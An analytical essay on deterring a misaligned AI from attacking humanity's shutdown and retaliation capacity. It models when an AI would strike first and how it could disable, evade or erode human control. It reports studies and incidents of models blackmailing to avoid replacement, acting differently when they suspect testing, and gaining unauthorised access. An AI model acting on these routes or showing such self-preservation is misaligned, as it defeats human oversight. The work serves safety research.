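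The sceptics seem right that no government could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. Their argument is weaker if they are claiming that governments will feel secure. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The United States is planning a large missile shield, Golden Dome, and France has announced a bigger arsenal.

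Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike forces will affect how it uses AI. A confident state has little reason to hand early warning or weapons to unproven software, while one that fears losing its forces, as North Korea or Pakistan might, could be more tempted to automate. This is a prediction from theory, and Horowitz says there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will bring AI into their nuclear systems. But if it is right, fear of a human rival could lead governments to put more AI into the forces that would have to survive an attack by an AI.

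### When the attacker is the AI

All these writers have a state in mind, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with goals of their own. The sceptics' conclusions therefore may not apply to a misaligned AI, even where their facts do.

An AI may already be inside the defender's systems, while a foreign state has to get in from outside. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that AI is moving into intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support around nuclear forces. Safety reviews have traditionally assumed that systems mostly behave as designed and that people can test them adequately. Williams warns that both assumptions may no longer hold.

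This weakens one of Fearon's main answers, isolating nuclear systems from outside networks. Isolation stops an intruder from reaching a system later, but it does not help if the software was already unsafe when it was installed or if an AI had influenced a component's design. In the formula, an attacker inside the supply chain raises *f*, and larger forces do not help against that.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that nuclear weapons are a primitive technology by today's standards. The first ones contained no computers, and current ones are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be more exposed.

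An AI might also need to achieve less than a state would. Fearon points out that disabling a rival's communications and computers would be temporary, so a state would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. But an AI that wanted time to copy itself to new hardware might need only a few days. Nuclear planners would count a force that recovered fully after a week as having survived, but that force could be too late to stop the AI.

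The AI also may not fear the same losses. A president deciding on a first strike would think about destroyed cities, and Winter-Levy mentions ethical and political restraints that helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. An AI may have no such restraints, and the loss of a city would matter to it mainly because of what the city supplied. It would therefore not need to be nearly certain of escaping retaliation. The greedy AI attacks if it thinks its chance of escaping is better than about 53 per cent, odds that leaders of a nuclear state would regard as suicidal.

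The AI could not rehearse the whole attack either, which may be the sceptics' most useful point. It could practise some parts, because ordinary companies use much of the same software as governments, and with access to a system it could model that system more accurately than an outsider could. But it could not test in advance how thousands of people would react or whether every isolated unit would fail, and trying to do so might reveal the plan to humans.

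Still, being unable to rehearse an attack does not by itself deter an AI, because uncertainty restrains the AI only if it raises the AI's average estimate of *s*. An AI that expects humans to destroy it soon may attack with poor odds and an untested plan. It also has less to lose if its attack fails halfway than a government with a country to protect.

An AI would probably lack an industrial base, at least at first. Pimpale's satellites and interceptors require factories, launch sites and a defence budget. Until an AI controlled these, it could not search the oceans on its own, and would have to use systems that humans had built or persuade humans to act for it. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a particularly bad version of this. In a catalytic war, a third party deliberately sets off a war between two nuclear-armed states, and Panda suggests that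 an AI could be the third party. The two states would then use up their forces on each other. Hardening and concealment would not prevent this, because the AI would not have to find or destroy anything.

### Which human means could survive

The human means of retaliation are best sorted by how much they depend on digital systems that an AI could reach, because a single fault that disables many of them at once limits survival more than their number does. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested any of them against an AI that was trying to disarm its opponents.

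| Means | Digital systems it depends on | What could disable it widely | Prospect of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown by the developer | The developer's servers and staff accounts, which the AI may itself use | One compromised control system | Poor |
| Remote disconnection by network and power companies | Each company's control systems, and the links between them | Software or equipment that many companies share | Poor to fair |
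| Uncrewed weapons | Guidance software, data links, targeting data | A shared software fault or the loss of the links | Poor to fair |
| Crewed aircraft and ground forces | Maintenance, supply and navigation systems | A fault in widely used parts or software | Fair |
| Missile submarines at sea | On-board systems, and a link for orders | A fault introduced before they sailed | Good |
| Manual disconnection on site | None, if switches and cables work by hand | Loss of access to many sites at once | Good, if trained people are nearby |

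Remote shutdown is the least likely to survive an attack because the AI may run on the same equipment that humans would use to stop it. Design can partly make up for this. For example, breaking OpenAI's Control Room would stop the AI instead of freeing it, but only on servers that still follow the rule to stop the AI when the Control Room fails.

Forces with human crews do better because crews can notice that something is wrong and improvise. But crewed forces can still fail together. Two squadrons with different aircraft, for example, may depend on the same supply database or satellite signals. If one fault in that database would ground both, they count as a single unit in estimates of what would survive.

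Manual disconnection comes closest to being a force with no common digital weakness. A person can open a breaker or cut a cable by hand without a network, and an AI would have to prevent this separately at each site. But the switches are in the AI's own data centres, so their locations are not hidden from it, and it may control the doors and alarms. Someone who knows which cables matter, including those from the backup generators, also has to be nearby. These problems differ from site to site, so a single cause is less likely to defeat every team.

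The countermeasures most likely to survive an attack may be the least effective against an AI that has spread. Remote shutdown can stop every copy on a developer's servers within a minute or so, but it is the easiest to disable beforehand. A team working by hand can deal with only one building at a time, and only if humans know the AI uses it. A missile submarine can threaten a country because the country cannot move its cities, but firing at cities where an AI runs on rented servers would mostly kill the people the submarine is supposed to protect.

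Suppose that crewed forces and manual teams together have a 0.9 chance of surviving and are certain to receive an order. If the AI depends on a few large sites, their retaliation might succeed with probability 0.7, which gives an *s* of 0.63 and deters even the greedy AI. If the AI can run on thousands of small machines, that probability might fall to 0.05, which gives an *s* of 0.045. This is too low to deter even the contented AI, although the forces are just as likely to survive.

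## Whether survivors could recognise the attack and give the order

The second factor in the probability of retaliation is the chance that someone orders the surviving forces to retaliate and they carry out the order. People have to notice the attack, work out that an AI is behind it, and reach someone with the authority to respond. That person has to decide to retaliate, the order has to reach the forces, and they have to obey it. Command and control is the military term for the people, sensors, communications and procedures that make this possible.

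If each of these six steps had a 0.9 chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of all six succeeding would be 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53. For the overall chance to reach the 0.8 used in the previous section, each step would need a chance of about 0.96.

### Nuclear command and control

American doctrine requires nuclear command and control to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists its five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once the president has decided. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for this work.

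*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes how little time the president would have if intercontinental missiles were launched at the United States. Satellites detect the hot exhaust within about a minute. By the fourth minute, warning teams must report how confident they are that missiles are coming. By the tenth, the commander of the nuclear forces has briefed the president on the options, and radars have begun to confirm the attack. The president then has about seven minutes to deliberate, because the order must reach the forces before the warheads explode, half an hour after launch.

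An attacker might try to kill the leaders before they could respond, which strategists call decapitation. The United States has hundreds of missile silos but only a few command centres, and Wright and Fetter estimate that as few as five warheads could hit the most important ones. They consider such a strike extremely risky for the attacker, since it could work only if leaders had too little warning to escape or give an order.

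States guard against decapitation partly by duplicating their means of command. The United States has aircraft from which the president and senior officials could stay in command. According to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), British firing orders travel by several routes, at least one of which can survive a devastating nuclear attack on the country. The prime minister can also name deputies who may order a launch if the prime minister dies.

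Leaders can also authorise retaliation in advance, a practice called pre-delegation. The National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) describes orders that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked the United States or major American forces abroad and there was no time or no way to reach the president. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could contact the president or a successor. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation".

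Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks indicates that such an attack has probably happened. The missiles have no locks that need a code from London, since there might be nobody left to send one.

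All of these arrangements involve the always/never dilemma, the difficulty of ensuring that weapons always launch when the leader orders it and never otherwise. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) classifies states by when they give commanders the practical ability to fire. Some do so in peacetime. Russia and North Korea appear to do so early in a crisis, and China does so only late in one. Giving commanders this ability early makes accidental and unauthorised launches more likely, while giving it late makes the force easier to decapitate.

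### Recognising an attack by an AI

The United States will launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. The two systems rely on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Suppose one suspicious incident in 1,000 is a real attack, and a sensor flags 95 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of harmless incidents. Fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents it flags are real attacks. If two such sensors, working independently, must agree, the share that are real rises to about 27 per cent, but the pair misses about 10 per cent of real attacks instead of 5.

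An AI's first strike might produce no signal as distinctive as the exhaust plume of a missile launch. It could begin with failed logins, dead telephone lines and power cuts, all of which can have ordinary causes. Most of the evidence would also pass through software that the AI might have altered, so two matching alarms, or two reassuring reports, could come from the same source. A person inspecting a substation would therefore provide a better second check than another computer display.

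The people interpreting the evidence may depend on AI. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know how much AI has shaped their picture of events, and that people under stress tend to trust machines too much. He mainly worries about errors and foreign manipulation. A misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses more directly if the defenders used a copy of it for their analysis.

After noticing the attack, the defenders have to attribute it by establishing who or what is responsible. This was a minor problem for Cold War planners. Feaver and Geers remark in their 2017 chapter, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, that ballistic missiles "have a return address", whereas most investigations of hacking end at an abandoned computer that someone else had broken into. An AI could route its attack through a rival state's networks. It could also hire or deceive people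 who did not know whom they were working for, and investigators who caught them might think they had solved the case.

Feaver and Geers expect circumstantial evidence to identify the attacker in a real cyberwar. This seems reasonable for wars between states, which usually follow a public dispute. But if an AI attacked during a quarrel between two governments, the circumstantial evidence would implicate the wrong party.

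*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control over AI, points out that investigators would have to ask what had happened as well as who was responsible. Even if they proved that an AI system carried out the attack, the system might be misaligned, hijacked by a human, or working normally in unusual conditions. A capable AI could also act faster than human analysts can work.

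### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The best evidence on how officials might handle this uncertainty comes from a two-hour tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues published the results that October. Fifty people, in groups of 11 to 14, played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

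In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

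All four groups spent much of the first half trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best response depended on it. If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. As Smith and colleagues note, a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. An AI that made its attack look Chinese could therefore delay retaliation and create conflict between the two governments best placed to retaliate.

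Players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre is itself a use of denial capacity, so humans may be able to act before identifying the attacker when the measure is mild and reversible, such as cutting a building's network links.

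In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also proposed measures that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one of the four groups raised the possibility that the AI had compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination, and its players asked for a separate, trusted means of communication.

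The exercise probably makes attribution look too easy. After a week of game time, the organisers told the players what had happened, whereas real investigators might take longer or reach the wrong answer. The report also does not measure whether any group's response would have worked. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people overlook under pressure, and three of the four groups apparently overlooked their own communications.

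### Getting an order through

Shanahan mentions faked audio or video of political and military leaders as a danger in a nuclear crisis. British firing orders have strong protection against forgery. Two authorised people handle each order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain check it against secret codes that match those used in London. According to Gower, the system has never failed to deliver a test message in more than fifty years of drills. However, nobody has been able to test the whole chain after a real nuclear attack.

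This kind of protection works because few people need the codes, and they have them before the crisis starts. Orders to stop an AI might have to reach power companies, network operators and data-centre staff in several countries, few of whom would have a code to check. They would then find it hard to tell a genuine call from a minister from a fake one, and an AI could use fake calls to stop a shutdown or to start one at the wrong site.

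Under Eisenhower's instructions, the commanders' authority ended once the president was back in contact. This rule protected civilian control, but it is a greater weakness against an AI, because one that could imitate a president convincingly might use it to call off the retaliation. Feaver and Geers describe a related problem in plans that pass command automatically to the next senior person. If communications fail and recover repeatedly, several people may appear to be president at the same time. An AI could cause this confusion deliberately.

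People may refuse even an authentic order. In a published reply to Gower, Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command of a British missile submarine, recalled an agreement not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gaping hole in the country's security. Engineers ordered to disconnect a building full of hospital records would have a similar reason to wait if they could see nothing wrong there. Training them to distrust unexpected messages would protect against forged orders but also make them slower to obey real ones.

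### Takeover without a first strike

A threat to retaliate has to be triggered by something. The AI may be able to avoid providing a trigger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control fades. The passive kind has no opening attack, and an active takeover could also be hard to see. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 military coup in Chile and suggests that an AI's preparations, like those of human conspirators, might leave few detectable signs. An AI takeover may be even harder to recognise than this comparison implies, because a coup becomes obvious once it begins, while an AI might never need to reveal that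 it was in charge.

Suppose the greedy AI faces a retaliation probability of 0.6, which is enough to deter it. Each year, some reasonable-looking change cuts that probability by a tenth. One year a company automates a control room, and the next it removes old manual switches. After three years the probability is about 0.44, which is below the AI's threshold of 0.47, although no one would call any of the changes an attack. The AI could then strike openly or let the process continue.

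A slow takeover is risky for the AI too. Its developer may replace it before it finishes, and people who discover the plan halfway through could still use whatever capacity they have left. A survivable capacity may therefore help even against a slow takeover, by ruling out a quick one and giving humans more time to notice what is happening.

Humans might also voluntarily give up their capacity to retaliate. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, propose building switches into every computer that could erase a superintelligent AI, partly to deter it. They suggest that "the easiest way" for the AI to respond is to persuade or manipulate humans into turning the switches off, by influencing political opinion. They also consider that an AI might bribe or blackmail the people who control the switches.

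Wittkotter and Yampolskiy offer no evidence that persuasion would be the easiest way, but their claim is plausible because the AI might not have to lie. Denial capacity costs money, can go wrong and may fall into the wrong hands. As the threshold model showed, a vulnerable capacity can also provoke an attack that would not otherwise happen. People can't dismiss every argument against the capacity as manipulation, since some are sound.

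Officials might also keep the switches but be unwilling to use them because too many services depended on the AI. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would therefore require every public service to have a basic version that works without the AI. They would also ban the AI from unsupervised contact with political leaders and from public debate on matters that affect it. The ban on contact would be difficult to enforce now, because anyone who drafts a policy with generative AI is in contact with it, and Shanahan reported in 2025 that US federal agencies were already trying out such systems.

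### Fast retaliation and false alarms

Giving more people the authority to retaliate, or letting them act sooner, makes retaliation harder to prevent and can make the threat of it more believable. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a leader who fears the consequences of nuclear war may hesitate to retaliate, so giving the decision to someone less likely to hesitate strengthens the threat. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, would have bypassed the normal chain of command and given authority to the officer on duty.

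This also increases the risk of mistakes. As Feaver and Geers point out, a commander who can retaliate without word from the president can also make an unauthorised launch look legitimate to everyone below them. With denial capacity, the mistake would be to destroy or disconnect data centres when no AI had attacked. A hostile state could provoke this mistake by faking an AI attack so that its rival would wreck its own computing industry, and a misaligned AI could do the same to get rid of a competing AI.

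Mistakes of this kind also weaken deterrence, because they endanger a peaceful AI and so increase *q*. Suppose that delegation raises the retaliation probability *s* from 0.4 to 0.55. If *q* rises only from 0.2 to 0.25, the greedy AI's threshold becomes 0.5 and delegation deters it. If *q* rises to 0.35, the threshold is about 0.57 and the AI attacks. Each percentage point added to *q* raises the greedy AI's threshold by about two-thirds of a point and the contented AI's by slightly more than one point.

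In the nuclear case, waiting is one way to reduce mistakes. Winnefeld (2019) argues that everyone would be safer if a country could delay its response than if it had to respond while under attack. British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. A nuclear power loses little by waiting if its forces can survive, but an AI could use the time to spread, so humans may have to act before they are sure.

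One answer is to give the teams that disconnect data centres by hand standing permission to do so, with instructions on paper. A team would not have to reach anyone or wait for an order, and the people who decided would also pull the cables. Only three of the six steps would remain: noticing the attack, attributing it and deciding. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 0.73, compared with 0.53 for all six.

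But a team that sees only one building knows less than a national command centre. If its chances of noticing the attack and of attributing it correctly were 0.8 each, its overall chance of acting would fall to about 0.58, which is hardly an improvement. Separate teams may also reach different decisions. If an AI runs at ten sites and can survive on any one of them, all ten teams must act to stop it. Independent teams with a 0.73 chance each would all do so only about 4 per cent of the time, whereas a single central order, if it got through, would reach them all. If the AI needs at least five of the ten sites, only six teams must act, and at least that many would do so about 89 per cent of the time. Local authority is therefore much more useful against an AI that needs a lot of hardware.

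It would also produce more false alarms. If 100 teams each had a 1 per cent chance a year of disconnecting their site by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a given year would be about 63 per cent. If two people at each site had to agree before disconnecting it, and their errors were independent, the chance would drop to about 1 per cent. Two colleagues looking at the same screens would not err independently, so the real figure would be somewhere in between.

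Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest switches that automatically trigger a shutdown when a regular all-clear signal stops. Nobody would need to notice an attack, but any fault in the signal would also cause a shutdown, and an AI that learned to imitate the signal could prevent one.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the team is allowed to do. Feaver and Geers think that delegation is much easier to justify for defensive measures than for counterattacks, and that blocking malicious software doesn't require knowing who sent it. Disconnecting a data centre in one's own country is closer to defence. A mistake would affect only one site and do no lasting damage, so permission to disconnect it would add little to *q*, far less than permission to blow up the building.

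Companies and the public might tolerate one unnecessary outage, but after several, even harmless ones, they would probably demand an end to local authority. An AI that could cause false alarms would therefore have a reason to do so for years before it attacked.

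## How AI systems behave under threat

Retaliation can deter an AI only if the AI cares what retaliation would do to it and considers this before acting. Neither is certain, because developers train an AI rather than write its goals directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI can learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in tests but different behaviour in use. The paper also argues that most goals would lead a capable AI to protect itself, which would at least give it something to lose.

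### Risk and the shape of an AI's goals

Suppose an AI can either have half of the world's resources for certain or fight for all of them, with a 60 per cent chance of winning and nothing if it loses. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as much is worth twice as much, fights because the gamble has an expected value of 0.6 and the sure half is worth only 0.5.

Another AI wants only a tenth of the world's resources and has no use for more. It rates the sure half at 1 and the gamble at 0.6, so it takes the half. If its satisfaction rises in proportion to its share until it has a tenth, it would accept anything above 6 per cent, whereas the linear AI would need more than 60 per cent.

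The easily satisfied AI is also easier to deter. Suppose that each AI has half of the resources in peacetime, that humans have a 0.2 chance (*q*) of destroying it if it waits, and that a takeover would use up a tenth of the resources. The retaliation probability needed to deter an attack (*s*\*) is about 0.56 for the linear AI and 0.2 for the satisfied one. The satisfied AI's threshold equals *q* because it already has all it wants and can gain only safety from a takeover.

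Some goals are all-or-nothing. If an AI's project required at least two-thirds of the world's resources, a guaranteed half would be worthless to the AI, so it would fight at almost any odds.

### Copies and successors

The threshold model gave a failed attack a value of 0. But humans might destroy the AI that attacked them and miss some of its copies, or a successor with the same goals might carry on its work. If *d* is the value to the AI of whatever outlasts its destruction, it attacks when

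(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *sd* > (1 − *q*)*w* + *qd*.

For the greedy AI in the earlier examples, raising *d* from 0 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.6, and raising *d* to 0.5 raises the threshold to 0.8. Once *d* reaches 0.6, which is what peace is worth to this AI, only guaranteed retaliation would remove its reason to attack.

Surviving copies make an AI that wants more than it has more willing to attack, but they make the contented AI less willing, because it attacks only out of fear and the copies give it less to fear. With *d* at 0.3, the contented AI values attacking a vulnerable human capacity at 0.68 and waiting at 0.70, so it waits where it would otherwise have attacked.

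Whether a copy counts as survival depends on what the AI values. An AI that cares only about results might see no loss in being replaced by a successor with the same goals, but one that cares about its own continued operation might not count even an exact copy as survival. The value of *d* may also be lower after a war than after an ordinary shutdown, because humans who had just been attacked would hunt down copies they would otherwise have left in storage.

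### Language models in simulated crises

Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI would be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of judgement that cause wars. But they caution that AI abilities develop unevenly and that systems trained on human data may inherit human biases. They also cite Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London and argued in 2018 that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

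Experiments with language models provide limited evidence of how AI systems behave under threat. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions a model used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026) ran longer and more detailed games in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other or against themselves, as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out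 nuclear war.

| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, because random accidents in the game replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

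The models reasoned about each other's fears. In a game about a feared first strike, Claude wrote that "both sides may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated. In another game it recognised the same spiral but escalated sharply anyway, reasoning that backing down would teach rivals that pressure worked. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat and lost the game on that turn. Understanding the reciprocal fear of surprise attack evidently did not reliably help the models escape it.

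Payne concludes that nuclear threats seldom deterred the models. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as strikes, and after 18 per cent of actual nuclear uses. The few threats that worked came mostly from models that had carried out earlier threats. The 25 per cent is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

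The rules of the game make the result less surprising. On each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead in territory ended the game at once. A sufficiently violent move could therefore win before the other side could reply. Even an all-out exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of the nuclear forces per turn, before adjustment for relative strength, so a model could lose with most of its missiles intact and no opportunity to fire them. In the first-strike scenario, the models were also told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, so striking early was a sensible response to the instructions. The games provide a good deal of evidence about how these models bargain and escalate, but little about whether a survivable second strike would deter them, because a side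 knocked out on territory could not retaliate.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening enemy cities, and it won six out of eight. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given the model a preference for restraint, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode it.

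The payoffs are another possible explanation. In one of the deadline scenarios, whoever held more territory at the end took everything. For a language model that was behind, the value of waiting fell each turn until it reached zero, at which point the threshold model also predicts an attack. The evidence can't separate the two explanations because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different plots. Payne's earlier paper *An analysis of AI decision under risk* (2025) suggests a third explanation, since it found that language models often follow prospect theory, a description of human choice in which people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. On any of these accounts, a system that has long been restrained may stop holding back when it expects to lose everything, and threatening to destroy it could make this happen sooner.

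The models' announcements were also unreliable signs of their plans when the stakes were high. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. People who trusted its announcements because of its low-level actions would have been unprepared for what it did when the stakes were higher.

### Models threatened with replacement

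In the war games, the state a model led faced destruction, but the model itself did not. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) came closer to the human-AI case by having models discover a threat to themselves. It gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or blackmail the executive over the affair.

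The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. When both were true, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When neither was true, most models behaved properly, although a few occasionally did harm.

The most informative version for deterrence is the one in which models faced only the threat of replacement. The emails made clear that the replacement would pursue the same goal, so an AI that cared only about its goal would have had no reason to object. The threat alone was still enough to lead many models to try blackmail, though some, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so much less often than when the goals also conflicted. In a separate scenario with no threat of replacement, a conflict of goals was enough to lead models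 to leak confidential documents to an outsider who shared their assigned goal.

These results are some evidence that language models act as if they had something to lose, but it is less clear that the models were weighing consequences. They had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about characters who fight for survival and machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that continues such a story may write the same email as one that has calculated its best option. Changing the odds of success would affect the calculating model's behavior, but it might not affect the other model's unless it also changed the story. The main scenario tested whether a threat provokes a model, but it included no threat of retaliation, so it did not test whether such a threat would restrain one.

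Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Anthropic ran similar scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and found almost no such behaviour. However, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and some of the misbehaviour returned when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion.

### Role-play and the suspicion of being tested

A model's behavior in a game may reflect the role it was given. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some of what they wrote about the uses of unpredictability repeats that briefing. He replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles, so the script is unlikely to explain everything. But a model's style in a game doesn't establish what it would do with real power. In the game, it loses nothing if its imaginary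 country is destroyed. It also doesn't have to carry out a plan over months, hide it from people who are looking for it, or risk its failing for reasons outside the scenario.

A model that has been wrongly told it is in a simulation can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody was threatening the models, so the incidents are not evidence about deterrence.

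In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

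In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. At those rates, researchers would observe blackmail in about 45 per cent of all runs if the model suspected a test in a fifth of them, and in about 9 per cent if it suspected a test in 95 per cent of them. The observed rate would be five times lower, even though the model would be just as willing to blackmail when it believed the situation was real.

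Even the gap between 55 and 6.5 per cent is ambiguous. A model may call a scenario real because it is already reasoning towards blackmail, in which case the belief did not cause the behaviour. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, if it decides that a contrived scenario calls for it to act as the villain. An AI that was planning an attack would have an especially strong reason to behave well whenever it thought humans were watching.

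### Why today's risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's researchers are unlikely to have missed strong hidden capabilities or severe misalignment in its models, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment they know about. One limitation it lists is that the company may underestimate how often models suspect they are being tested.

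The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

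If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, deterrence has little to do with the present peace. Today's models are not powerful enough to attempt a disarming strike on humans, so the fact that they haven't tried does not show how they would weigh retaliation if they could. The main reason for calling the risk low would disappear if models became capable enough, and their capabilities may already be growing faster. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

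## Ways to weaken the incentive to attack first

Humans could make a first strike less attractive by changing any of the quantities in the threshold model. They could raise the retaliation probability (*s*) or the losses that a takeover would bring the AI (*c*), make peace safer (a lower *q*) or more rewarding (a higher *w*), or slow the shift in power. The table shows how three of these changes, each made alone, would affect the retaliation probability needed to deter the two AIs in the earlier examples. A negative number means the AI keeps the peace even if humans cannot retaliate.

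| Change | Greedy AI's threshold | Contented AI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (*q* = 0.2) | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| *c* rises by 0.2 | 0.31 | −0.28 |
| *w* rises by 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.09 |

Any of these changes would satisfy the contented AI, but deterring the greedy one would still require a fairly strong threat. Most real policies change several quantities at once, and some reduce one danger while increasing another.

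### A capacity that is harder to disarm

Hand-operated switches, crewed forces and equipment of different kinds raise *s*, because a single fault is less likely to disable them all. While humans are still putting these in place, an AI that sees its opportunity closing may strike. Humans can reduce that risk by starting before any AI could disarm them, and by starting with measures that do little to alarm a peaceful AI, such as circuit breakers that people open by hand.

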